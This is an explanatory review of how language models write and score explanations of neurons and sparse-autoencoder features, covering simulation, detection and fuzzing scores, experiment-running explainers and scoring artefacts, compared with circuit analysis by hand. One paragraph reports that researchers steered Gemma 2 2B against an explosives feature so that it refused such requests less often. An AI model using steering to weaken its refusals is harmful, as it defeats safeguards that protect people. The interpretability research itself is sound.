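# Explaining neurons with language models, compared with analysing circuits by hand

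## Neurons, features and circuits: what there is to explain

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Developers design a language model's training, but they do not write the procedures the trained network follows, and in almost all cases they do not know them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way of recovering these procedures as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, propose a description of what each part does, and test that description.

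Researchers get such descriptions in two main ways. In one, a language model receives a record of when some part of a network was active and writes a short phrase describing that part, such as "responds to misspelled words". In the other, circuit analysis, researchers use experiments to trace how several parts of a network together produce one behaviour. In both cases, the network under study is called the subject model, and any single part that gets an explanation is called a unit.

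### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of a running total at that position, and each layer adds to the total. After the last layer, a matrix converts the total at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

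The running total is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself, with every layer "reading" from it and "writing" to it by addition. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that no other channel connects the parts across layers and positions.

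Each layer has two stages. The first consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. In "The capital of France is", a head at the word "is" can copy information from the position of "France". The head gives a weight to every position up to and including its own, takes a weighted mix of the information at those positions, and adds the result to the stream at its own position. Separate sets of parameters control where a head copies from and what it copies.

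The second stage is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called a feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. It consists of neurons, each with a list of input weights, a, and a list of output weights, b. If x is the residual stream at some position, the neuron computes a single number, its activation n = g(x · a), where g is a simple nonlinear function that typically flattens negative values. The neuron then adds n × b to the stream. An MLP layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

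Because every part adds its output to the same running total, the final scores are a sum of contributions from the original embedding, each head and each MLP layer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows how researchers use this sum to measure how much a single head or neuron directly contributes to a given word's score. This measure leaves out any indirect effect a neuron may have by changing what later parts do.

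### Neurons with several meanings

Neurons are easy to interpret when they respond to one recognisable property of the input, but only some do. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle. They also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimised to activate it contained whiskers, fur and shiny car bodies, so it was not detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. They make connections harder to interpret too. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them covers 25 possible relations.

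Neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offer the superposition hypothesis as an explanation: a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that corresponds to a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons. An n-dimensional space can fit only n directions at right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other, because when one is strongly present, the others appear to be weakly present. If each feature is rarely present, interference is also rare, and a nonlinear function can filter out much of it.

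Elhage and colleagues tested this on very small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. So superposition occurs in at least some networks, though they thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real models. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that features at perfect right angles also produce polysemantic neurons if their directions do not line up with the neurons. A polysemantic neuron on its own is therefore weak evidence for superposition.

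### From activations to features

Researchers most often look for meaningful directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the subject model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) gives the standard form. An encoder computes f = ReLU(Wx + c) from the activation x, where W and c are learned numbers and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. The list f is much longer than x, with one entry per feature. A decoder then rebuilds x by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its entry in f. Training rewards an accurate copy and penalises the use of many features at once, so typically fewer than 1% of features are active on any given input.

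A small example shows why this can work. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses three colours in two dimensions; take instead three properties of text, with these directions:

- French: (1, 0)
- computer code: (−0.5, 0.87)
- recipes: (−0.5, −0.87)

A passage of code with strength 2 gives the activation (−1, 1.74). The first number alone is polysemantic, since a recipe of the same strength would also make it −1. The encoder multiplies the activation by each of the three directions, which gives −1 for French, 2 for code and −1 for recipes. ReLU sets the negative values to 0, leaving 0, 2, 0. The decoder multiplies the code direction by 2 and gets (−1, 1.74) back exactly.

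The trick depends on sparsity. If a passage is both French and code, each at strength 2, the activation is (1, 1.74) and the encoder returns 1, 1, 0, which identifies the right features but at half their true strength. If all three properties are present at strength 2, their directions cancel to (0, 0) and the encoder can't recover any of them.

Real SAEs learn their directions from data, and their copies of the activations are inexact. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million features. When the SAE's copy replaced the true activations, the model predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. So even a very large dictionary leaves out much of what the subject model uses.

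An SAE also doesn't name its features. A feature is a direction and a record of when it was active, and somebody has to describe what the record shows. Kim and colleagues give two easy examples. A feature active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" tracks mathematics, and one active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" tracks spelling mistakes.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Records of activity show only correlations, so researchers find out what a unit does by changing it and watching how the rest of the network responds.

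Ablation removes a unit's contribution. The simplest version sets the unit's activation to zero, and a less disruptive one sets it to its average over many inputs. If the model then fails at some task, the unit probably mattered for it. However, the model may also fail because a value of zero may put the network into a state that never occurs on real text. Ferrando and colleagues caution experimenters about this problem.

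Activation patching replaces the activation of one part of a model with the activation that part had on a different input. Suppose a researcher runs the model on "The capital of Italy is", saves the output of one attention head, and substitutes it for that head's output in a run on "The capital of France is". If the answer shifts from "Paris" towards "Rome", the head carries information that distinguishes the two countries. The experiment can't detect information that is the same for both prompts, such as that the answer should be a city.

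Steering adds a direction to the model's activations while it generates text. For example, one would add the direction of the French feature above at every position and check whether the text switches to French.

### Three claims that an explanation can make

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish explanations of what causes a part to activate from explanations of what happens afterwards, and would prefer to have both. The second kind can be divided in two, so an explanation of a unit can claim up to three things: which inputs activate it, how it affects the output, and what role it plays in a computation involving other parts.

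A neuron's effect on the output can differ from what its inputs suggest. Suppose a neuron in a middle layer is active on the names of cities, such as Lagos, Oslo and Lima. "Responds to city names" correctly describes its inputs. But at a city name the model is predicting the next token, and this neuron's output weights mainly raise the score of the comma, as in "Lagos, Nigeria". Steering with the neuron would therefore produce commas rather than text about cities.

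Suppose the model reads "Amara lives in Lagos and Ben lives in Oslo. The city where Amara lives is". At the last word, an attention head in a later layer attends to earlier positions where the neuron was active and copies a name from there. Other parts of the model determine whether it copies Amara's city or Ben's. In this computation the neuron marks where the possible answers are, and the commas are irrelevant. If researchers ablate the neuron at both city names, "Lagos" loses most of its probability. Neither a list of activating texts nor the steering experiment would have revealed this role. In another model with an identical neuron, the head might rely on a different marker, and the same ablation would change nothing.

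So evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. Shi and colleagues' survey focuses on this problem and grades results on a six-level scale, from the presence of a feature in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. People may be able to describe a feature well even if the network does not use it. Nearly arbitrary features can also score well. On several common evaluations, SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones.

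### Why people began to automate

Studying one unit carefully takes time, and there are many units. Kim and colleagues report that a typical SAE has 16,384 to 262,144 features, each with dozens of activating examples, and that past studies usually inspected around a hundred features by hand. At ten minutes per feature, the smallest of these SAEs would take one person about 2,700 hours. The GPT-4 SAE, with 16 million features, would take more than 1,300 years of full-time work.

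The work on vision circuits published from 2020 shows what it takes to explain a neuron thoroughly. Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, and they gave seven arguments that the curve detectors in InceptionV1 really detect curves. They generated images that maximise a neuron's activation, collected natural images that activate it, drew artificial curves, and rotated images until the detector for the next angle took over. They then examined the weights to see how simpler line and curve detectors feed the neuron and how later neurons for circles and spirals use it. Finally, they set the weights of a replacement by hand. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared such handmade neurons with the originals and found that they roughly match across a range of sizes and angles. Together, these tests are strong evidence about both what activates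 the neurons and what role they play in the network, although Olah and colleagues could not rule out that they also respond to some rare second stimulus. The evidence covers one family of neurons in an early layer of one model. Language models proved harder to explain. Elhage and colleagues started in 2021 with transformers of at most two layers and left out the MLP layers, partly because they had had much less success in understanding them.

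Automatic labelling predates the use of language models to explain neurons. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared units in image networks with 1,197 visual concepts that people had marked in a large set of images. For each unit, they took the regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% and measured their overlap with each concept (the shared area divided by the combined area). They used the best-matching concept as the label if the overlap was above 0.04. In the last convolutional layer of one network, human raters accepted 71% of these labels for interpretable units, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, because the list had few good words for simple patterns. Bau and colleagues also rotated the last layer's representation, which leaves the network's abilities unchanged, and the number of distinct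 concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. In that network, at least, single neurons were better candidates for a label than random directions. However, the method cannot give a good label to a unit that responds to something outside the list.

MILAN, a system that Hernandez and colleagues (2022) present in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, generates descriptions instead of choosing them from a list. Crowd workers described some 20,000 units, three workers to a unit, based on the 15 images that activated each unit most, and a captioning model learned from their descriptions. To label a new unit, MILAN searches for a phrase that is likely given the unit's images but unlikely for units in general, which favours specific phrases such as "patches of grass near animals". On a measure of similarity to human descriptions, MILAN's labels scored 0.31 to 0.38, compared with 0.21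 to 0.25 for Network Dissection's. MILAN also made plain mistakes, such as labelling a unit that responds to brass instruments "noodle dishes". Hernandez and colleagues called the descriptions partial and potentially noisy, but they also tested them causally. They ablated 13 neurons that MILAN had labelled as text detectors in a classifier that had learned to rely on words written in the corner of images. Accuracy on images with misleading words rose by 4.9 percentage points, or 3.1 when the number of neurons was chosen without using such images. A year later, OpenAI applied the idea to language models, using GPT-4 to describe the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 XL, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) recount in *Automated Interpretability*.

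## How a language model writes and scores an explanation

Most automatic explanations of language model units come from some version of a pipeline that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). It uses GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2 XL, the subject model. As the explainer, GPT-4 reads texts on which a neuron was active and writes a short phrase about the neuron. As the scorer, it uses only that phrase to predict how active the neuron will be on other texts. The explanation gets a higher score when these predictions are more accurate.

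### The original pipeline

Bills and colleagues first ran GPT-2 XL on a large sample of text and recorded the activation of every neuron at every token. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) report that the sample contained 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens, and that the explainer received the five excerpts with the neuron's highest activations. Atkinson and Feucht instead report 50,000 excerpts and the top 20. The explainer worked from the excerpts with the highest activations because these led to better explanations than random excerpts did.

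The prompt began with a few solved examples. It listed each excerpt as a column of tokens, with each token's activation beside it, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10. The explainer answered with a phrase.

The scorer then received this phrase and some new excerpts without their activations. At each token, it assigned a probability to every whole number from 0 to 10, and the simulated activation was the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities. For example, if the scorer gave 8 a probability of 0.7 and 6 a probability of 0.3, the simulated activation was 7.4.

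Many neurons are inactive on nearly all text, so a small random sample of new excerpts may contain no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which use a mix of random excerpts and the excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly. This mix makes the scores steadier but over-represents the kind of text that the explanation was written to fit.

### The simulation score

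The last step compares the simulated activations with the true ones. Take a made-up neuron with the explanation "words for boats" and an excerpt of six tokens:

| Token | The | old | ferry | left | the | harbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the two rows. If aᵢ is the true activation at token i, sᵢ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are the averages of each row, then

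r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² )

The averages are 2.5 and 1.67. The products in the numerator add up to 43, and the two sums of squares are 63.5 and 37.3. So r = 43 / √(63.5 × 37.3), or about 0.88. A perfect match would score 1, and guessing would score 0.

The score is high even though the explanation largely misses one of the neuron's two strong responses. "Words for boats" doesn't cover harbours, and the scorer predicted 2 for "harbour" when the true value was 6. The score stays high because the scorer was nearly right about "ferry", which has the largest value in both rows and so contributes most to the sum. Even with a prediction of 0 for "harbour", r would have been 0.72. The correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so doubling all the simulated values would leave it unchanged.

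Bills and colleagues had a stricter test as well, which puts the simulated activations back into the subject model. If the explanation captures what matters about the neuron, the model's predictions should barely change. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula for this ablation score, which in simplified notation is

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(mean)

D(simulated) is the average change in the model's next-token probabilities when simulated activations replace the true ones. D(mean) is the change when the neuron's average activation replaces them at every token. Both changes are measured with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. An explanation scores 1 if the simulated activations change nothing, and 0 if they do no better than the average. If D(simulated) were 0.002 and D(mean) were 0.010, the score would be 1 − 0.002/0.010 = 0.8. Computing this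 score for every neuron took too much computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* raises the concern that explanations could pass information to the scorer in a way people can't read, since GPT-4 both wrote and scored them. As a check, people compared explanations, and they preferred the ones with higher scores.

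### Results for GPT-2

OpenAI released explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI judged most of these neurons "not very interesting". The vast majority of explanations scored poorly. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) quotes an average score of 0.151. A correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activations. Lee and colleagues got a similar average of 0.12 when they ran the original prompt on randomly chosen neurons, with GPT-4 as the explainer and a GPT-3.5 model as the scorer.

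Human contractors who did the same task wrote better explanations than GPT-4. Average scores rose slowly with stronger explainers, and larger scorers also did better but didn't reach human level. Scores fell steeply as the subject model got larger. They also fell in later layers, which OpenAI suggested might explain the lower scores for larger models.

A low score can mean that the explainer missed the pattern, that the scorer misapplied a good explanation, or that the neuron has no short explanation. One experiment gives some idea of how much the neurons themselves contributed to low scores. Bills and colleagues started with random directions in activation space, had GPT-4 explain each direction and simulate its activations, and then adjusted the direction so that its activations correlated better with the simulation. After several rounds of this in layer 10, the directions scored 0.718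 on average, compared with 0.147 for that layer's neurons. So GPT-4 could explain and simulate a unit quite well if it had a short explanation. But the procedure optimised the directions for this score, so it shows only that explainable directions exist in the layer, and GPT-2 may not use them.

Scores also improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples to its explanation, then revised the explanation based on the neuron's activations on them. Several later systems extend this idea.

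### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation took too much compute for SAE dictionaries with millions of features, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed scores that require less. They reasoned that, because features are rarely active, whether a feature is on or off accounts for most of the variation in its activations. A good explanation should therefore let a reader sort texts into those that activate the feature and those that don't.

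In detection, the scorer reads the explanation and five texts in random order, and answers yes or no for each text. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts per feature. Ten of the activating texts came from each tenth of the feature's activation range, so weak activations counted as much as strong ones. The score is the balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two kinds of text:

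balanced accuracy = ½ × ( TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP) )

TP and FN are the numbers of activating texts that the scorer accepts and rejects, and TN and FP are the numbers of non-activating texts that it rejects and accepts. If the scorer accepts 80 of 100 activating texts and 30 of 100 non-activating texts, its balanced accuracy is ½ × (0.80 + 0.70) = 0.75. This equals plain accuracy because there are equal numbers of both kinds of text. On ordinary text, most features are active less than 0.1% of the time, so a scorer that always answered no would have a plain accuracy above 99.9% but a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

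Fuzzing works the same way, except that some tokens in each text are marked and the scorer has to judge whether the marks are right. One example in Paulo and colleagues' prompt has an explanation about player positions in American football, especially the tight end. The correct answer is yes for a text in which the words "tight end" are marked. It is no for a text about offensive line coaches in which "about" and "men" are marked, even though that text is about football. The score is again balanced accuracy, with correctly and incorrectly marked texts in place of activating and non-activating ones.

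Both methods need only a one-digit answer per text. The table gives Paulo and colleagues' estimates for scoring each feature on 100 texts. Simulation appears twice because it has a cheaper version, which predicts all the activations in a text at once. This version requires the scorer's probabilities for the tokens in its own prompt, which providers of the leading closed models did not make available.

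| Method | Input tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features, Llama 3.1 70B | Cost per 100,000 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. At the prices in the table, fuzzing alone would cost about $10,000 for that many features, so the $1,300 estimate can't include scoring each feature on 100 texts.

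With Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and scorer, the median explanation of a feature in Gemma 2 9B scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Explanations assigned to features at random scored 0.51 on both. Features of an SAE with random weights scored 0.55 and 0.54, so the trained SAE's features were easier to explain in this test. The trained features also scored significantly higher than neurons, even when Paulo and colleagues made the neurons sparser by counting only the most active ones at each token.

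To see whether the scores agree with human judgement, Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 explanations on a four-point scale against about 700 texts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Fuzzing and detection therefore did about as well as simulation, which takes more compute, though 81 explanations is a small sample.

The same explanation can get very different scores from different methods. One feature in Gemma 2 9B was active on phrases such as "is needed" and had the explanation "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer could identify the marked words as verbs of this kind. It scored 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing, because nearly every text contains such a verb and the explanation doesn't narrow down which texts activate the feature. Another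 explanation, about web links containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. Marked links are easy to distinguish from other marked words, but simulation also required predicting which parts of the link the feature was active on, and the explanation left that out. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one score.

Papers compute these scores in different ways. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports detection as an AUC, the probability that the scorer ranks a random activating text above a random non-activating one. An AUC of 0.75 is not equivalent to a balanced accuracy of 0.75, although a scorer that guesses would get 0.5 on both.

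### Which examples the explainer sees

Paulo and colleagues found that explanations based on 40 examples from the whole range of activations got better fuzzing and detection scores, on average, than explanations based only on the strongest examples. Those based on the strongest examples were good at excluding non-activating texts but missed many of the weaker activations.

One of their features is active on the word "buffer" and related words. Given only the top examples, the explainer wrote that the feature is about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. This explanation scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Given examples from the whole range of activations, the explainer also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93. The feature seems to depend on spelling as much as on meaning, which was not clear from the top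 examples alone.

Using examples from the whole range can also make an explanation worse. Another feature's top examples were about food, and many mentioned leftovers. An explanation based on these scored 0.89 on both measures. An explanation based on the whole range missed this pattern and vaguely described prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. It scored 0.57 and 0.54, close to chance. One remedy would be to write an explanation from each kind of sample and keep the better one. The scoring texts would have to cover the whole range, because the first explanation of "buffer" looks accurate when tested only on top examples.

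Excerpt length is another limit. Paulo and colleagues used excerpts of 32 tokens and expected their pipeline to do badly on features that depend on longer stretches of text.

### Better prompts and more drafts

The original prompt put a number after every token, which made it hard to read and about four times as long in tokens as the text itself. Lee and colleagues tried simpler layouts. The most successful gave the explainer the plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens, and it cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the mean simulation score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125, and the average rating by five of the authors, who did not know which prompt had produced which explanation, rose from 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5. With GPT-4 there was no significant difference on either measure, so for a strong explainer the simpler layout apparently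 mainly saves money.

Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, got larger gains by generating many explanations and keeping the best. They wanted to describe all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Neurons in this model can have strongly negative activations as well as strongly positive ones, so each neuron needed two descriptions. Their procedure had four stages:

1. They collected each neuron's most extreme excerpts from a million chatbot conversations and a large sample of web text.
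2. GPT-4o mini wrote 50 candidate descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, with a different selection of excerpts and solved examples each time.
3. A scorer simulated the neuron's activations from each candidate, and the candidate with the highest simulation score won.
4. They fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the winners, and used this new explainer to write 25 candidates for every neuron in the model, again keeping the best.

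Candidate explanations of the same neuron can vary widely. Of five candidates for one neuron, one said it responded to mentions of stability and reliability, and scored 0.08. Another listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", and scored 0.86. The neuron was responding to a pair of letters, which an explainer that focuses on meaning can easily miss on its first attempt.

Scoring so many candidates with a large prompted model would have been too slow, so Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a small scorer, with 8 billion parameters, to output activations directly. The whole project cost about 4.6 cents per neuron. The average score of the best candidate rose smoothly with the number of candidates, but with quickly diminishing returns. The original GPT-4o mini needed 150 candidates to match what the fine-tuned version achieved with 50. Some standard prompting techniques, including step-by-step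 reasoning and adding more than one solved example, made the results worse. Choi and colleagues suspect that these techniques made the candidates less varied.

They then compared the automatic descriptions with those of a human expert, one of the authors, on 100 random neurons. The expert saw the same excerpts, could check a description's score and try again, and wrote roughly three descriptions per neuron. On new excerpts, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the expert's 0.55. However, the scorer was trained on descriptions much like the automatic ones, so it may have scored them higher for their style. With an ordinary prompted scorer, the automatic descriptions still scored higher, averaging 0.38 to the expert's 0.34, but the explainer had 25 attempts per neuron and the expert only about three. This comparison supports the claim that the pipeline is about as good as an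 expert who spends under four minutes on each neuron, but it didn't include anyone who had studied a neuron for days.

The same descriptions scored 0.61 with one scorer and 0.38 with the other. Neither score can be compared with the 0.151 from 2023 to measure progress, because the scorer, the subject model and the texts all changed.

### Explainers that run experiments

All the explainers so far could use only the examples they were given. If every example that strongly activates a feature contains both a French word and a technical term, those examples aren't enough to determine which one matters. A researcher would write a French sentence about cooking and an English one about software, and see which activates the feature.

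MAIA, which Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues built in 2024 for image networks, runs experiments on neurons automatically. According to Atkinson and Feucht, a vision-language model, GPT-4V, receives a set of tools and a question, such as what a given neuron responds to. The model can look up the images that activate the neuron most, generate new images from a description, edit existing ones, and keep a log of the results to plan the next experiment.

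The researchers compared MAIA's explanations with MILAN's and with those of people who had the same tools. For each explanation, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for unrelated images. A separate copy of GPT-4 then picked, from the pooled prompts for all three sources, those that should activate the neuron most and least according to each explanation. If an explanation is good, the images from these two sets of prompts activate the neuron very differently. The researchers also built artificial neurons whose correct descriptions they knew. For these neurons, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's and slightly preferred them to the human ones.

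For language models, a good experiment often needs texts that nearly activate the feature, because random texts are so easy to rule out that an overly broad explanation can pass. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) search for sentences that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature. They also divide each explanation into components and refine it through a branching tree of revisions. They report that the components and the tree both improve explanations, and that the harder sentences reveal biases in existing methods.

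SAGE, from Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), has the explainer write its own test sentences. It begins with the ten strongest examples of a feature and four candidate explanations. For each candidate, GPT-5 writes a sentence that should activate the feature, and the system measures whether it does. GPT-5 then accepts the explanation, rejects it, revises it, or keeps it for now and tries a different sentence. If several distinct explanations remain, SAGE reports them all, which allows for polysemantic features.

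SAGE's tests can correct or confirm a feature's label. The one-shot label for a feature in Qwen3-4B described it as responding to English negative contractions with "n't", but the feature stayed at zero when SAGE tried "won't" and "don't". It responded specifically to the ending of "can't". Another feature, in Gemma 2 2B, had a label about synchronising parallel processes in code, especially through locks. SAGE confirmed this for several programming languages and found that a sentence about turning the lock on a door had no effect.

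Han and colleagues compared SAGE's explanations with those on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their explanations. Both used GPT-5 and the same top examples, so the difference in scores should come from SAGE's testing. To measure generative accuracy, a language model writes new sentences from the explanation alone, and the score is the share that activate the feature to at least half of the maximum in its top examples. Averaged over the twelve combinations of model and layer in their results, generative accuracy was 0.30 for Neuronpedia's explanations and 0.59 for SAGE's. The simulation score, measured on texts with high, medium and low activations, was 0.64 for Neuronpedia's and 0.71 for SAGE's.

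The second gain is smaller and probably the fairer measure of SAGE's advantage, because SAGE keeps explanations that lead to activating sentences, which is almost what generative accuracy measures. An explanation can also score well on generative accuracy while being too narrow, since describing one reliable trigger is enough to write sentences that activate the feature. The comparison covers only 120 features, ten per layer.

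*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a similar loop that tests each explanation on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 closely matched texts that should not. The loop ranks competing explanations on seven measures, including versions of detection and fuzzing, and revises them to address the weakest results. For one feature, the first explanation was about expressions of knowledge and understanding in technical troubleshooting. After revision, every leading explanation mentioned informal French, which the first had missed. For another feature, explanations about computer code and about scientific writing remained closely ranked, and the system flagged the feature as polysemantic.

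Their main quantitative result is weaker than it looks. They compared the first explanation with the results of up to four rounds of revision, and counted how often a revised version ranked first. It did so for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude Sonnet 4. But if five explanations were equally good, one of the four revised versions would rank first 80% of the time by chance, which is about what Gemini and Claude achieved. With GPT-4o mini, the first explanation ranked first 37% of the time, well above the 20% expected by chance. The French example shows that revision can repair a bad explanation, but these results are no evidence that it usually improves one.

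Two of the seven measures also have problems. The detection measure is an F1 score, which combines the share of accepted texts that activate the feature with the share of activating texts that the scorer accepts. If half the texts activate the feature, a scorer that accepts every text gets an F1 score of 0.67, so broad explanations can still score fairly well. The paper's fuzzing measure marks one or two random tokens in an activating text and counts how often the scorer agrees that these tokens caused the activation, but given a precise explanation, the scorer should usually disagree.

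The same system can also look for features worth explaining. It takes groups of prompts, such as Spanish and non-Spanish ones, and uses a statistical test to find features that are more active in one group. A language model then filters these candidates, keeping between 0.2% and 4%. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando used the system to search for features related to explosives, then steered Gemma 2 2B against the direction they found. The model became less likely to refuse a request about explosives but still refused an unrelated illicit request. This was a causal test, though it used only a handful of prompts.

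### Methods in use in late 2026

Much of the 2023 design is still in use. Neuronpedia's page for one feature of Gemma 2 27B shows two labels. o4-mini wrote one from token and activation pairs, OpenAI's original format, and it describes words for changing size, such as "downsize" and "upscale". Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the other, "scaling up and down", using a newer method that also uses the feature's effect on the output. For scoring, van der Ben and colleagues still treated simulation, detection and fuzzing as the standard measures in July 2026. They found that the scores depend more on pipeline choices than on which type of SAE produced the features.

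Explainer models have become much stronger. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared Neuronpedia labels written by different models for features from two layers each of Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B. Across the six layers, generative accuracy averaged 27% for the default labels from GPT-4o mini, 41% for GPT-5 and 43% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues found little difference between Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as explainers, but they scored explanations with fuzzing and detection, which may be less sensitive to the precision that a stronger model adds.

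He and colleagues' own explainer reached 49%. It receives the feature's direction instead of example texts, and it learned from feedback about which of its explanations led to sentences that activated the feature. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also trains a model to describe a feature from its direction, so nobody has to collect examples for each new feature.

Explainers that run experiments still need a lot of compute. SAGE uses at least 26,500 tokens per turn, and most features need several turns. Even one turn for each feature in a dictionary of 100,000 would take about 2.7 billion tokens, more than ten times as many as labelling each feature in one shot with a 2,000-token prompt. Running experiments is feasible for the few dozen features that matter in an investigation, but one-shot labelling is still the practical choice for a whole dictionary.

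## What the scores measure

A score is supposed to measure how well an explanation fits a unit, but it also depends on how the pipeline builds its test texts, which texts it samples, and how simple the unit is. Researchers test for these influences by removing something that should matter, such as the explanation or the subject model's training, and checking whether the score drops.

### Scoring without the explanation

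Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, asks how well a scorer could do without reading the explanation. Most of the study uses Neuronpedia's stored runs of fuzzing, the test with marked tokens, for an SAE on GPT-2 small. Each run has 20 texts that activate the feature and five that do not.

In an activating text, the program that builds the texts marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest activation in that text. A non-activating text has no such tokens, so the program gives it a fixed number of marks, equal to the average number of active tokens in the activating texts, rounded up. This average includes weakly active tokens below the 30% threshold, so non-activating texts usually have more marks, with an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 for activating texts.

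If a feature is active on two tokens in each text, one strongly and one weakly, every activating text has one mark and every non-activating text has two. One of the stored runs has these counts, and answering "no" for every text with two marks classifies all 25 texts correctly.

Over 500 randomly chosen features, this counting rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that scored the same runs. The rule has an unfair advantage because it is given the number of marks in the non-activating texts. A version that estimates this number from the run scored 0.905. Chen then tested that version, without further changes, on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the program's code. The same code reproduced the order of the texts in all 2,030 stored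 runs, which is good evidence that the reconstruction is right.

The position of the marks also shows which texts are activating. The program cuts each activating text to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which therefore falls on the ninth token in 91.3% of cases. For non-activating texts, it restarts its random number generator from the same seed every time, so the marks fall in the same places, which almost never include the ninth token. A similar rule works for simulation, where predicting an activation of 1 at the ninth token and 0 elsewhere gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations.

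The table compares several such rules with language models on the same data. The first three rows give balanced accuracy and the last gives the simulation score.

| Test data | Rule that ignores the explanation | Rule | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, GPT-2 small | Count the marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
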